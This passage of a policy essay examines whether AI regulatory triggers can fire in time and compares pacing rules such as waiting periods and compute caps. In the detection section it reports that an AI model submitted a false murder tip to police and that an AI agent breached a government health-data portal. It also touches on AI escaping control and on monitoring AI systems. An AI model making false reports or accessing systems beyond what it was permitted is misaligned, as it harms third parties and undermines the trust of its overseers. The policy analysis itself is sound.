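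A faster declaration might not have achieved much by itself. An independent review in 2021 concluded that WHO could have declared the emergency about a week earlier, but it also called February 2020 a lost month because many governments waited to see what would happen. Many of them introduced strict measures only after 11 March, when the Director-General called the outbreak a pandemic, a word that had no legal force under the regulations. WHO's trigger went off while there was still time to prepare, but it did not require anyone to act.

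Countries amended the regulations in 2024, and the changes took effect for most of them in September 2025. They discussed an "early action alert" for events that are not yet emergencies, but left it out of the final text. Instead, they added a level above the existing one, called a "pandemic emergency". It applies to an international emergency that is spreading widely, or is likely to, and that threatens to overwhelm health systems and cause serious social and economic disruption. This may help governments focus on the worst outbreaks, but it does not address the problem in 2014, when the first alarm came late.

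### When graded alarms help

Officials delay an all-or-nothing alarm because a false one does serious harm and they have no smaller step to take. During the Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018, WHO's committee declined three times to recommend declaring an international emergency before it agreed in July 2019. It worried, among other things, that other countries would close their borders and stop trade. A milder alert that released money and sent in experts with less publicity would have been easier to issue.

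Public alarms can also cause the harm they warn about. A regulator who announces that a bank is weak may start a run on it, and declaring a health emergency can scare airlines and aid workers away from a country that needs them. Officials therefore have good reason to begin with private steps, but they can also use this risk as an excuse never to go further.

Having several trigger levels doesn't help if the indicator is late. Prompt corrective action has five categories, but they all depend on capital, and nearly half the banks that failed after becoming undercapitalised had been so for two quarters or less. Examiners' ratings, which run from 1 (best) to 5, drew on much more information and still often changed abruptly. In 65% of the failures GAO reviewed, the overall rating skipped 3 as it worsened, for example going from 2 to 4 in one quarter. An AI law could have the same problem if it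 based several trigger levels on one capability test and a new model reached them all at once.

Even when the steps are small, regulators may not take the first one, as the American buffer shows. Cheap responses to early signals, such as extra inspections, should therefore be automatic, while officials keep discretion over expensive ones. Congress did nearly the opposite in banking when it let regulators do nothing about the early signals and required them to act only on the late one.

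### Applying the banking design to AI

In July 2026 Mehta proposed applying much of Basel III to AI. The plan would start as a voluntary pilot and cover the models that companies use internally, which are often their most capable and face the least regulation. It would include a government clearinghouse to receive reports of dangerous capabilities or security breaches and pass them to expert groups with prepared responses. Prepared responses matter because GAO's watch-list figures show that regulators had plenty of information about failing banks but did not act on it.

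The other part is a set of "safety buffers". A riskier model would need more testing, more independent audits and tighter limits on its access to tools and networks. Mehta scores a model on how much damage it could do, how consistently it behaves safely under pressure and how thoroughly people have tested it. The testing score counts expert hours, weighted by the testers' independence and access. Under Mehta's illustrative weights, 1,000 hours of testing by a fully independent team would count in full if the team had full access to the model's internals, but as 200 hours if it could only send the model queries as a customer would.

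In Mehta's proposal, the Capability Surge Index has the same role as the credit gap in banking. The proposal's best feature is that it backs up the index with failed danger tests, rather than relying on a single slow indicator. Mehta also borrows a defence against manipulation from banking. Banks that use their own models to calculate risk-weighted assets have tended to choose favourable assumptions, so the Basel rules now stop the total from falling below 72.5% of what a standard formula gives. AI companies would similarly have to publish a score from a standard table beside their own.

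The analogy between banking and AI holds best for weaknesses that companies share. Several banks can hold the same bad loans, and several AI companies can rely on the same training data or cloud provider, so a regulator who looks at one firm at a time will miss the danger. The analogy also holds for advance planning. Large banks write "living wills" that explain how to wind them up safely, and Mehta wants AI companies to prepare similar plans for shutting down a model.

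The scheme is weaker on measurement. Mehta acknowledges that AI has no equivalent of a balance sheet for an auditor to check and no market that continually reprices a company's risk, and that its capabilities change over weeks or quarters, while credit cycles last years. The scheme could therefore give false assurance by looking more rigorous than it is. The term "buffer" also overstates the protection, because a bank's capital absorbs losses after something has gone wrong, whereas an hour of testing can only make a failure less likely.

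Banking regulators also have long data series and repeated crises to study. The Basel Committee could compare indicators across two dozen countries, and GAO could check warning signs from the 1980s against 295 later failures. Nobody has comparable data on AI disasters, and regulators can't delay acting until they do. Mehta suggests exercises, such as a simulated theft by an insider, to measure how quickly the system responds. These would be worth running, but they cannot show which index score comes before a catastrophe.

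Banks also have a safety net when they fail. When prompt corrective action came late, the insurance fund paid depositors and the government rescued some of the largest institutions, so the delay cost tens of billions of dollars. Mehta notes that AI has no lender of last resort. A threshold that is tolerable for banks may therefore trigger action much too late for an AI system that could cause irreversible harm.

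## Would triggers fire in time if AI progress is fast?

Without a safety net like the one banks have, a trigger for dangerous AI has to leave enough time to prevent the harm. The lead time is the time between the crossing of a threshold and the harm, and the response lag is the time people need to react. A trigger works only if

lead time > response lag = detection + decision + implementation

Responding to a trigger requires detecting that a model has crossed the threshold, agreeing on what to do, and implementing the safeguards or restrictions. In 2026 these steps usually took months, which is too slow for the fastest-moving parts of AI development. A timely response is more likely for dangers that arise only once a capability reaches the general public, because defenders have some extra time before then.

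### Where to set the threshold

Suppose detection takes two months, decision three and implementation six, for a total of 11. If the indicator doubles every D months, it will grow by a factor of 2^(11/D) before the response takes effect, so the threshold has to be below the danger level by at least that factor. The table also shows results for a three-month lag.

| | Doubles every 12 months | Doubles every 6 months | Doubles every 3 months |
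|---|---|---|---|
| Growth during an 11-month lag | 1.9-fold | 3.6-fold | 12.7-fold |
| Highest safe threshold, as a share of the danger level | 53% | 28% | 8% |
| Growth during a 3-month lag | 1.2-fold | 1.4-fold | 2-fold |
| Highest safe threshold, as a share of the danger level | 84% | 71% | 50% |

A legislature that underestimated the pace of AI progress would respond too late. It might expect the indicator to double every 12 months and set the threshold at 53% of the danger level. If the indicator instead doubled every three months, models would become dangerous less than three months after crossing the threshold, and the response would arrive about eight months after that.

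The calculation assumes that somebody knows the danger level. If the true level might be half the best estimate, regulators have to halve the threshold as well.

### How fast the indicators are moving

One of the best-known measures of AI progress is METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that a model completes about half the time. In January, METR (2026) estimated that the time horizon had doubled about every 197 days over the whole period it had studied, but every 131 days since 2023. At the faster rate, it grows 5.9-fold in 11 months. If a model became dangerous when it could do a month-long project (about 170 working hours), the threshold would have to be about 29 hours for the trigger to fire 11 months earlier.

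In data up to December 2025, Epoch AI also found that the best score on its capabilities index had risen almost twice as fast over the previous two years as over the two years before that. The acceleration began in April 2024, as companies turned to reinforcement learning.

Models' ability to choose experiments, which matters a great deal for recursive self-improvement, has been growing at the fastest rate in the table. In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn tested this ability on eight open-ended AI research tasks, with a fixed coding agent running the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 human experts on each task, and models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

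Tests can also become obsolete about as quickly as legislators can write them into law. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the example of CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce the results of published research from the original code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test 15 months later.

These figures may overstate the general pace of AI progress. Epoch AI cautions that the acceleration may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check, since reinforcement learning works best where checking is easy. A regulator therefore needs the growth rate of the particular ability it is worried about. AI's ability to help with biological weapons, for instance, may not grow as fast as its skill at choosing experiments.

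### How long detection takes

Two incidents from the summer of 2026 show that outsiders can wait months to hear about a problem. In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The site marked the tip as spam, but it took two months for anyone to detect and report the incident, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026). In June, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the Australian government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

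Neither incident did much direct harm, and companies might look harder for something worse. But both involved systems outside the company, so an affected organisation could in principle have noticed. If a model has a dangerous ability it has not yet used, there is no affected organisation to notice it.

Strict reporting deadlines do little to help when companies are slow to discover incidents. New York's RAISE Act gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days. If a company takes two months to discover an incident, the stricter deadline reduces the total delay from about 75 days to about 63.

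Testing takes time too. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that, because of limited capacity, METR may not measure a model until some time after its release and may skip some models altogether. The results can also be very imprecise. The newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. At a doubling time of 131 days, that range covers about 16 months of progress.

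The most informative case is a trigger in Anthropic's own safety policy, a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. METR describes this threshold as an early warning. In its August risk report, Anthropic said the signs suggested that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of 2. METR read the unredacted version and calculated that Anthropic's figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

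*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces what happened next through the documents Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. It said it was still "evaluating the implications".

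If the crossing did happen by mid-July, recognising it took nearly four months, and deciding how to respond had only begun. Anthropic had better data than any regulator is likely to have, and METR had spent 11 weeks examining much of it, but the result was still imprecise. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate of the acceleration was about 2, but ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. A threshold of 2 is therefore well inside the margin of error.

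Outside review can correct a company's mistakes, but it adds delay. In May, more than two months after Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) concluded that the report had not adequately supported its findings about automated research, partly because they relied on a small staff survey.

### How long it takes to decide and act

The time it takes to pass an AI law varies a lot.

| | Proposed | Took or takes effect | Time |
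|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, entry into force | April 2021 | August 2024 | 39 months |
| EU AI Act, enforcement powers over general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2026 | 63 months |
| EU Digital Omnibus on AI | November 2025 | July 2026 | 8 months |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months |
| California's AB 1, if it passes in 2027 | December 2026 | January 2028 | 13 months |

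Even the fastest of these laws took eight months, and it mostly postponed duties. If the indicator is doubling every three months, a government that waits for a dangerous capability before it starts drafting will probably be too late.

If the legislature has passed a trigger in advance, the only remaining delay is the time needed to apply the law. That can be short if the order is simple, as it was when Anthropic shut off two models in June 2026. Building a safeguard takes longer. Anthropic, for example, allowed six weeks for better protections against hacking. If a rule demands security that nobody yet knows how to provide, companies can comply quickly only by stopping the work.

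### The months before a capability spreads

Lead time depends on who could do the harm. If the threat is criminals who need a model without safeguards, the harm may not occur until someone releases an equivalent model with downloadable weights.

Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed ones. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). Both gaps are shorter than the 11-month lag in the example. By Epoch AI's estimate, a trigger that fired when the first closed model acquired a hacking ability would take effect four or five months after the ability became freely available.

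Still, the gap makes the threshold easier to set. If the gap adds six and a half months of lead time and the indicator doubles every three months, the threshold can be about 35% of the danger level instead of 8%. The gap provides this extra time only while the closed model's safeguards hold and nobody steals its weights.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls this period an "adaptation buffer". Like Narayanan and Kapoor, she expects that stopping an ability from spreading would require ever more intrusive controls, so she would use the buffer to build defences.

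For cyberattacks, she suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, putting the best models' abilities into defensive software before attackers can use them, and planning for recovery. For biological attacks, her examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and detecting outbreaks sooner. She calls these a sketch, since she is not an expert in either field.

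Toner describes two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the open release of models with a new dangerous ability, and researchers can get better at predicting which abilities are coming, so defenders can start sooner. A trigger could do both, for example by delaying open releases and funding defences once a closed model passes a test.

This is probably the most natural way to combine hedging and resilience, because a modest restriction gives time for defences that outlast it. A hospital may be able to install software updates in three months, but a national programme to replace old hospital equipment would take years. The slower defences have to start before any trigger fires, so they belong among the "no regret" policies.

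Toner accepts that the strategy might fail, and she would be pessimistic about society's chances if several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval. She also limits her argument to misuse by people, and is less confident that adaptation would help against AI systems that escape human control.

### Models used only inside companies

A company can use a new model for its own work long before releasing it. Rules that apply on release don't cover this period. For example, Anthropic's high-scoring model from September 2026 was still unreleased in early December.

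Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* why internal use can be riskier than public use. Companies may remove safeguards for their staff and use "helpful-only" models, which try to comply with any request. They may also let a model read private code, start training runs or direct other AI systems, which an outside customer's chatbot can't do on the developer's servers.

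American rules cover internal use of AI models unevenly. SB 53 and the RAISE Act define deployment as making a model available to a third party, and require a public transparency report only then. Both laws also make large developers assess the risks of internal use and send confidential summaries to the state every quarter. They require a company to review its assessments before it uses a model "extensively" internally, but neither defines that word. A proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would ban deploying models that did not comply, but only if they left the developer's custody.

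The EU's AI Act may reach further, because it covers systems that a company puts into service "for own use". Kwon and Casper think this probably includes most working internal models, though nobody has tested this. Regulators would still learn less about these models than about marketed ones, because developers must submit a detailed report on a model only when they place it on the market.

Quarterly summaries are better than nothing, but an indicator that doubles every three months can double between one summary and the next. Kwon and Casper describe a company that assesses a system in January, then retrains it and connects it to new tools every day in February. If the company considers each change minor, it may have no duty to report again until the next quarter, even though the system has become much more capable.

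Outsiders who can't see a company's internal models may also miss an acceleration in progress. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at Anthropic's released models could still argue that there had been one jump and no lasting change of pace, but that this argument fails once the unreleased models are included. A trigger based only on released models might therefore have missed the acceleration.

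A legislature could close much of this gap by attaching duties to the start of a large training run or to a model's first internal use. It would also need a way to check. Kwon and Casper point to nuclear power, where inspectors work on site with access to live monitoring data. Embedded evaluators could do the same at AI companies. They would shorten detection time more than a faster reporting deadline could, because they would not have to wait for the company to notice and report a problem.

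### Four ways to gain time

A regulator can set early-warning thresholds with a wide safety margin of the kind Karnofsky suggested, and companies have shown that this is workable when the response imposes little burden. According to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, OpenAI and Google DeepMind released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because of concern about weapons, without proof that the models were dangerous. A burdensome response is much harder to justify so early. A threshold at 8% of the danger level would probably apply to every leading model, which would amount to early restriction.

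A forecast that AI will cross a threshold can trigger a rule. Anthropic's policy already allows this, since its threshold would apply if the company were to "observe or expect" a doubling. This is sensible because benchmark results reflect research done months earlier.

However, recent forecasts have often underestimated the pace of AI progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, one forecaster says they had predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours for the end of 2026, with only a 20% chance of more than 40 hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February, was already around 12 hours. If the horizon grew at the rate METR measured in January, it would reach nearly 70 hours by the end of the year.

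A law could allow for such errors by using the pessimistic end of a forecast. For example, strict duties might apply once independent forecasters saw a 10% chance that a threshold would be crossed before regulators could respond. But the forecasters would need the companies' data. Anthropic kept its own forecasts for future models out of METR's published assessment, so outsiders cannot judge the basis for its November announcement.

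Companies can build safeguards, and regulators can draft and rehearse orders, before they are needed. In the example, this might cut implementation from six months to one, reducing the total lag to six months. An indicator that doubles every three months would then grow fourfold during that lag instead of 12.7-fold. Some of the preparation would be wasted if the danger never came, though shutdown drills and better security are useful anyway.

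**Automatic defaults.** The law can specify what happens if nobody makes a decision. For example, it might restrict a model as soon as it crosses a threshold and offer a quick appeal to a developer who thinks the test was wrong. This removes the three months spent deciding and, together with prepared responses, leaves a lag of three months, most of it spent on detection.

A stricter default would also remove detection time from the lag. The developer could not use a new model internally, or train a more capable one, until tests on the new model were complete. Testing could then take two months without the risk growing. However, this would delay every model, including the safe ones.

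### If AI speeds up AI research

The examples so far assume a constant doubling time, but doubling times could shrink if AI makes AI research faster. If the first doubling takes three months and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before, the indicator would grow about 60-fold during an 11-month lag, compared with 12.7-fold at a constant doubling time. The threshold would then have to be below 2% of the danger level. With a three-month lag, the indicator would only double in either case. Shortening the lag therefore protects much more reliably than lowering the threshold.

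Some evidence suggests that AI has begun to speed up AI development. According to Lorica, METR tentatively attributed about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration to AI assistance, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a far larger effect on researchers. Cotra works at METR but was not involved in the assessment. Her reasoning has three steps:

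1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. If algorithms normally provide half of it and AI speeds up only that half, they must improve three times as fast to double the total.
2. Better algorithms require both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, in a simple model where output depends on the square root of each, tripling the output through labour alone takes nine times as much labour.
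3. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the effect has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace.

Cotra estimates that AI now speeds up researchers' work about tenfold, though she calls the number very uncertain. If it is right, a company's researchers could do about nine years of work at the old speed during an 11-month response lag, though overall progress would advance by only about 22 months' worth. Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure of about 12, but METR's criticism of the February survey is a good reason not to give such reports much weight.

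Fixed early-warning thresholds would do worst under these conditions, because regulators would have based the safety margin on a growth rate that no longer applied. Forecasts would help only if forecasters recognised the change in time, and experience in 2026 suggests that many would not. Forecasts are still worth using as an additional alarm, since a false alarm does little harm if it leads only to more testing.

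Responses prepared in advance would remain useful as long as detection was also fast. AI could help by running tests and searching a company's research records for signs of trouble. Anthropic plans to record its critical development work and use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems. A regulator would have to check that the monitoring AI was reliable. Courts and construction crews would also not speed up as much.

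Automatic defaults would work best if progress is fast, particularly the strict version, in which companies cannot take the next step until the tests are done. It is the only one of the four that does not depend on guessing the speed of progress correctly. It also limits the speed of development, which brings supporters of triggers close to the AI Futures Project's position that companies should slow down before the danger is clear.

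*Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* warns that progress might accelerate just as very dangerous abilities emerge and the usual ways of keeping models under control stop working. That would be a bad time for a regulator to still be preparing. The presentation also lists bottlenecks that could prevent this acceleration, such as slow experiments and the need to retrain each model from scratch, but argues that none of them is decisive. If one of them limited research to about twice its old speed, a trigger with a three-month lag could still work at a threshold high enough to spare most models.

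## Would limits on the speed of development work better?

If a government needs 11 months to respond to a threshold and the danger arrives in three months, it can try to respond faster or slow development down with pacing rules. Some of these rules take effect only once there is evidence of danger, as other triggers do, and some apply immediately. The immediate ones don't depend on anyone noticing the danger in time. But mild versions seem to gain only weeks or months, and strict ones are costly and could let China take the lead. They look more useful for giving triggers extra time than for replacing them.

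### How pacing became a live proposal

In late July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. Leicht and Singer (2026) report in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that it had nearly 1,400 signatures by mid-September. The letter did not specify when to use the tools it asked for. A week after the letter appeared, Lifland and colleagues defined pacing the frontier as controlling when companies in one country, or worldwide, develop AI above a specified level of capability.

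Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the first of two essays, on 12 September. *'Pace the Frontier,' They Say. But Who Sets the Pace?* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that he defined pacing as companies taking enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators confirming this, not as halting training. His plan had three steps: companies would let in embedded evaluators, democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and those countries would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments.

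*'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all agreed in public by that evening. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, had disagreed two days earlier.

Agreeing was easy because nobody had yet said what a company would have to do. Leicht and Singer pointed out that the industry still needed a common standard, a way to check compliance, and a government willing to bind any company that refused. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubted that the industry could restrain itself at all. Amodei had compared outside monitoring of Anthropic to bank supervision, and Karpf replied that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. Karpf also noted that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale.

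The US government was reluctant at first. President Trump said he was unconcerned about AI risks, and the Speaker of the House said it was up to companies to make AI safe. But by the end of November there was a White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which in Amodei's account advocated embedded evaluators or similar steps across the industry. Such outside access does not slow development, but inspectors would need it to enforce a speed limit.

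In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei outlined a federal law that would require embedded evaluators and set a speed limit to stop AI from building its own successors unaided. He wants the law to set a minimum that states can exceed (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

### Limits that wait for evidence

In November, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed common limits that would bind the leading laboratories until their ability to monitor models reaches a milestone. Pretraining loss, part of his suggested measure, is a poor basis for the limits, but the proposal's structure would work with a better indicator.

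The structure resembles Utah's prescribing pilot, where a strict rule applies first and is loosened if the evidence is good. A laboratory that wants to build a stronger model has a reason to improve its monitoring, and the limit stays in place if the result is ambiguous. But somebody has to define the milestone, and if the laboratories do it themselves, they will be tempted to choose one they expect to reach soon.

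A private agreement could also break down or face legal challenges. Leicht told the Carnegie Endowment that if one major developer refused to join, almost as much risk would remain as before. Some people also argue that the president could use antitrust law to stop companies from coordinating. David Sacks, an investor who co-chairs a council of presidential advisers, dismissed the antitrust concern. In a post that Hendrix quotes, he told companies to slow down if their own models scared them and to stop pretending that they needed permission to "form a cartel". He is right that a company can hold back its own model, but a common limit is meant to address each company's expectation that the others will carry on.

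Safety-case pacing also depends on evidence. If outside auditors reject a company's safety case, the company must halt development until it addresses their concerns. The rule adapts to the danger without anyone having to guess how fast AI is improving, and it puts the burden of proof on the company, which has most of the information.

In August, Lifland and colleagues described a version in which a regulator caps the risk of human extinction or a similar disaster that each company may create, for example at 1% a month. (A company that used its full allowance every month would create a risk of about 11% over a year.) They liked that companies would have a reason to agree on safer methods, even if these were ten times less efficient, and could move faster whenever they had a strong case for safety. But they warned that risk assessment is subjective, which makes the rule more vulnerable to an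 incompetent or malicious government than a simple limit would be.

Amodei's outline is similar in many ways. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and the government could block training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Lifland agrees that the government should have this power but expects its decisions to be contested.

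### The case against safety cases

By November, the AI Futures Project had come to oppose using safety cases as the main method for now. Westover begins the group's argument by imagining a magic box that reveals whether deploying a given model would directly cause harm. He thinks that blocking only the deployments shown to be harmful would still be a mistake, for several reasons.

One risk is that a hostile state could steal and use the research of a company that is close to building a model too dangerous to deploy. A rule about deployment doesn't prevent that. Westover points to recent security failures at AI companies. He concedes that it might be better to continue until AI can help secure the companies' systems, and pause then, but he objects that safety-case pacing leaves security out of the decision about whether to pause.

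His comparison with braking near a cliff also applies, even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is.

Late action also makes coordination harder. Rivals have little reason to believe a company that promises to stop once things become dangerous, whereas a company that makes a real sacrifice by slowing down now shows that it is serious. Nobody knows in advance when a conditional pause will begin, so it could also leave governments too little time to negotiate an international agreement.

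The rule could even hide the danger. If bad behaviour can get a model blocked, companies have a reason not to release it and not to run it on tasks where it might misbehave, such as hacking tests. The public would then know less about what the best models can do.

Without a magic box, the problems get worse, because nobody yet knows how to show that a dangerously capable model is safe. Westover predicts capture, and without a standard, auditors could also treat companies differently for reasons unrelated to safety. A smaller worry for him is that auditors might instead block progress for too long, which would delay the benefits of AI and could let an adversary get ahead.

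Some of these objections apply mainly to a rule that covers only deployment. Amodei's outline also covers training and internal use, and it counts weak security among the risks to assess. A safety margin would help with the braking problem. The coordination objection is harder to answer, because a rule that requires no sacrifice today gives a rival government no evidence of good faith.

Westover's best argument is that the science needed to assess risk reliably does not yet exist, but this is also a problem for the immediate limits he supports. A government that imposed such a limit would eventually have to decide when to relax it, and could not do that well without the same science. He proposes using the time gained to develop it.

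### Limits that apply immediately

As a stopgap, Westover suggests barring companies from using models less than six months old, or models made after January 2026, for AI research. Companies could also be required to cut the computing power they use for this research, perhaps to 10% of its level at the end of 2026 or even to zero.

The age limit is a strict form of the waiting period that Amodei proposes for significantly more capable models. That period would last 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend it substantially. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on each model that "advances the frontier".

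A waiting period has a useful property that its supporters could make more of: it restricts companies more when AI is improving quickly, without anyone having to measure the speed. Suppose better models double the speed of research every 12 months. Researchers who have to use three-month-old models would then work at 84% of the speed they could otherwise reach. If the doubling takes six months, they work at 71%, and if it takes three months, at only 50%. (This ignores the further effect that each later model also arrives later.)

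The weak point is the definition of a new model. A company could avoid a wait that applies only to "significantly" better models by improving its models in many small steps. But if the wait applies to every small change, a company could have to hold back a bug fix for three months.

A compute cap restricts research more directly. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a cap on the share of a company's computing power that goes into making models more capable. To make this checkable, each company would follow three steps:

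1. It logs every job that runs on its chips, with details such as the user, the type of chip and the hours used.
2. It sorts the jobs by whether they help to improve capabilities, using both AI and human reviewers, and converts the different chips into a common unit.
3. It publishes the totals, and an independent auditor verifies them.

In their example, a company spends 64% of its computing power on capabilities research, 19% on serving customers and 4% on other research, such as safety. One possible reallocation cuts capabilities research to 19% and raises serving customers to 51% and other research to 11%. Work that improves both safety and capabilities counts towards the cap, which closes an obvious loophole but penalises some useful safety research.

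A cap set as a percentage of a company's computing power weakens as the company grows. If the total doubles every year, 15% of it will equal 64% of today's total in a little over two years. A regulator would have to keep lowering the percentage or set an absolute limit.

Leicht thinks that limits on inputs such as compute are popular because they are easy to measure and agree on, but that companies could game them fairly easily. The most obvious way would be to blur the line between research and other work. For example, a company can serve customers and then train on the results, so Larsen and Dean count customer use that feeds into training as capabilities work. They admit that there are many edge cases and that a precise definition is hard to give.

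Lifland and colleagues had proposed a way around part of this in August. Companies would spend at least 70% of their computing power on outside customers and 25% on safety research, leaving 5% for everything else. They would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety research, so auditors would not have to judge whether it was genuine. A company that used the research to develop a secret advantage would have to reveal it. But publishing a real advance in capabilities would help every rival, including foreign ones.

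### How much time they might gain

The AI Futures Project has estimated the effect of several rules with its own forecasting work.

| Rule | Assumptions | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | Applies throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, and 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90 day wait | Starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months, respectively |
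| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Other research continues | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 15% cap on capabilities compute | Starts in January 2027 | About a year to the "intelligence explosion", when AI rapidly improves itself |

The figures for the two waiting periods and the pretraining delay are medians, and Lifland stresses how uncertain they are. He says it is generous to assume that a 60–90 day wait would cover every improvement, so a real rule would probably achieve less. Larsen and Dean call their estimate for the cap rough and say they are not very confident in any detail of their proposal. All the estimates come from people who want a slowdown and expect very fast progress without one. I would not base a law on any single estimate, but together they are useful for comparing the rules.

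The third row concerns the delay that Anthropic announced with Amodei's second essay. The company moved the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January, mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. The estimated effect is so small because Anthropic's researchers kept working in the meantime, and the eventual run can use whatever they learn. Amodei calls six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both views can be right, since a company may lose much of its lead through a delay that barely changes when dangerous AI arrives. Readers of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) disagreed about the motive. One wondered whether the gap was just a normal part of the training cycle, while another replied that Anthropic was also moving many researchers from capabilities to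 safety.

In the earlier example of a trigger with an 11-month response lag, an extra two months would rarely prevent a late response, while an extra year would cover the whole lag.

### Pausing, and the problem of China

Amodei gives three reasons for rejecting a full pause: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He thinks the right choices by developers and governments can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it.

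Lifland thinks that reducing the risks to a very low level would require many years of slowdown. The United States does not lead China by that much, so he wants to follow a pause with an international agreement. If China refused, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the race.

The disagreement is mostly about how hard safety is. A waiting period is about long enough if each new model needs a few more months of careful work, but even the 15% cap is far too weak if the problem needs a decade. Larsen and Dean accept that their own proposal has this limitation, and would use the year it gained to put a more durable policy in place.

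The most common objection to any slowdown is that it would help China (Leavy 2026, *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*). Amodei himself says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a one-year delay that only American companies observed could erase the lead.

The AI Futures Project replies that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which train on the outputs of American models and could steal American research, because they would have less to copy. That seems likely, but the size of the effect matters. Suppose China loses half a month for every month the United States delays. A 12-month delay would then shorten the American lead by six months, which is all of it at the low end of Amodei's range. A two-month delay would shorten it by one month. The objection is therefore strong against a long delay by one country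 and fairly weak against a short waiting period.

Amodei would also protect the lead by keeping export controls on chips. China's foreign ministry dismissed his September essay as "fearmongering", though Singer thinks its position could change if Chinese companies begin to see dangerous behaviour in their own models. Leicht doubts that competition with China will keep stopping American politicians from acting, because the lead is large enough, and the recent pace of AI development alarming enough, for them to act.

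### Objections from supporters of resilience

A limit on research applies to a stage Narayanan and Kapoor consider less important than deployment. If hospitals and firms take years to adopt each advance, slower research would delay useful products without making anyone much safer. A compute cap is also more precautionary than a trigger, because it applies before anyone has demonstrated a dangerous capability.

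Sacks prefers to rely on companies' existing incentives. A company whose model enables a damaging cyberattack faces huge liability claims, and customers avoid models that behave unpredictably. Amodei agrees that a new law should not weaken liability but does not think liability is enough. His argument is stronger for catastrophes, because no company can pay for damage that exceeds its worth.

Leicht makes a case for pacing that supporters of resilience might accept. He compares it to flattening the curve in a pandemic, where slowing the spread keeps hospitals from being overwhelmed. Someone could oppose every safety requirement for AI models and still want slower progress, so that defenders can deal with one generation of hacking tools before the next arrives. He also argues that a frightened government with no prepared method will use a blunt one, such as shutting down a laboratory or two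 or banning new models, and a modest speed limit might prevent that.

A compute cap would have the side effect of freeing computing power from research to serve customers. This would make existing models cheaper and help people adopt them, which this camp should like. But slower progress protects a hospital only if somebody pays to fix its computers in the meantime.

### A limit that the state can move

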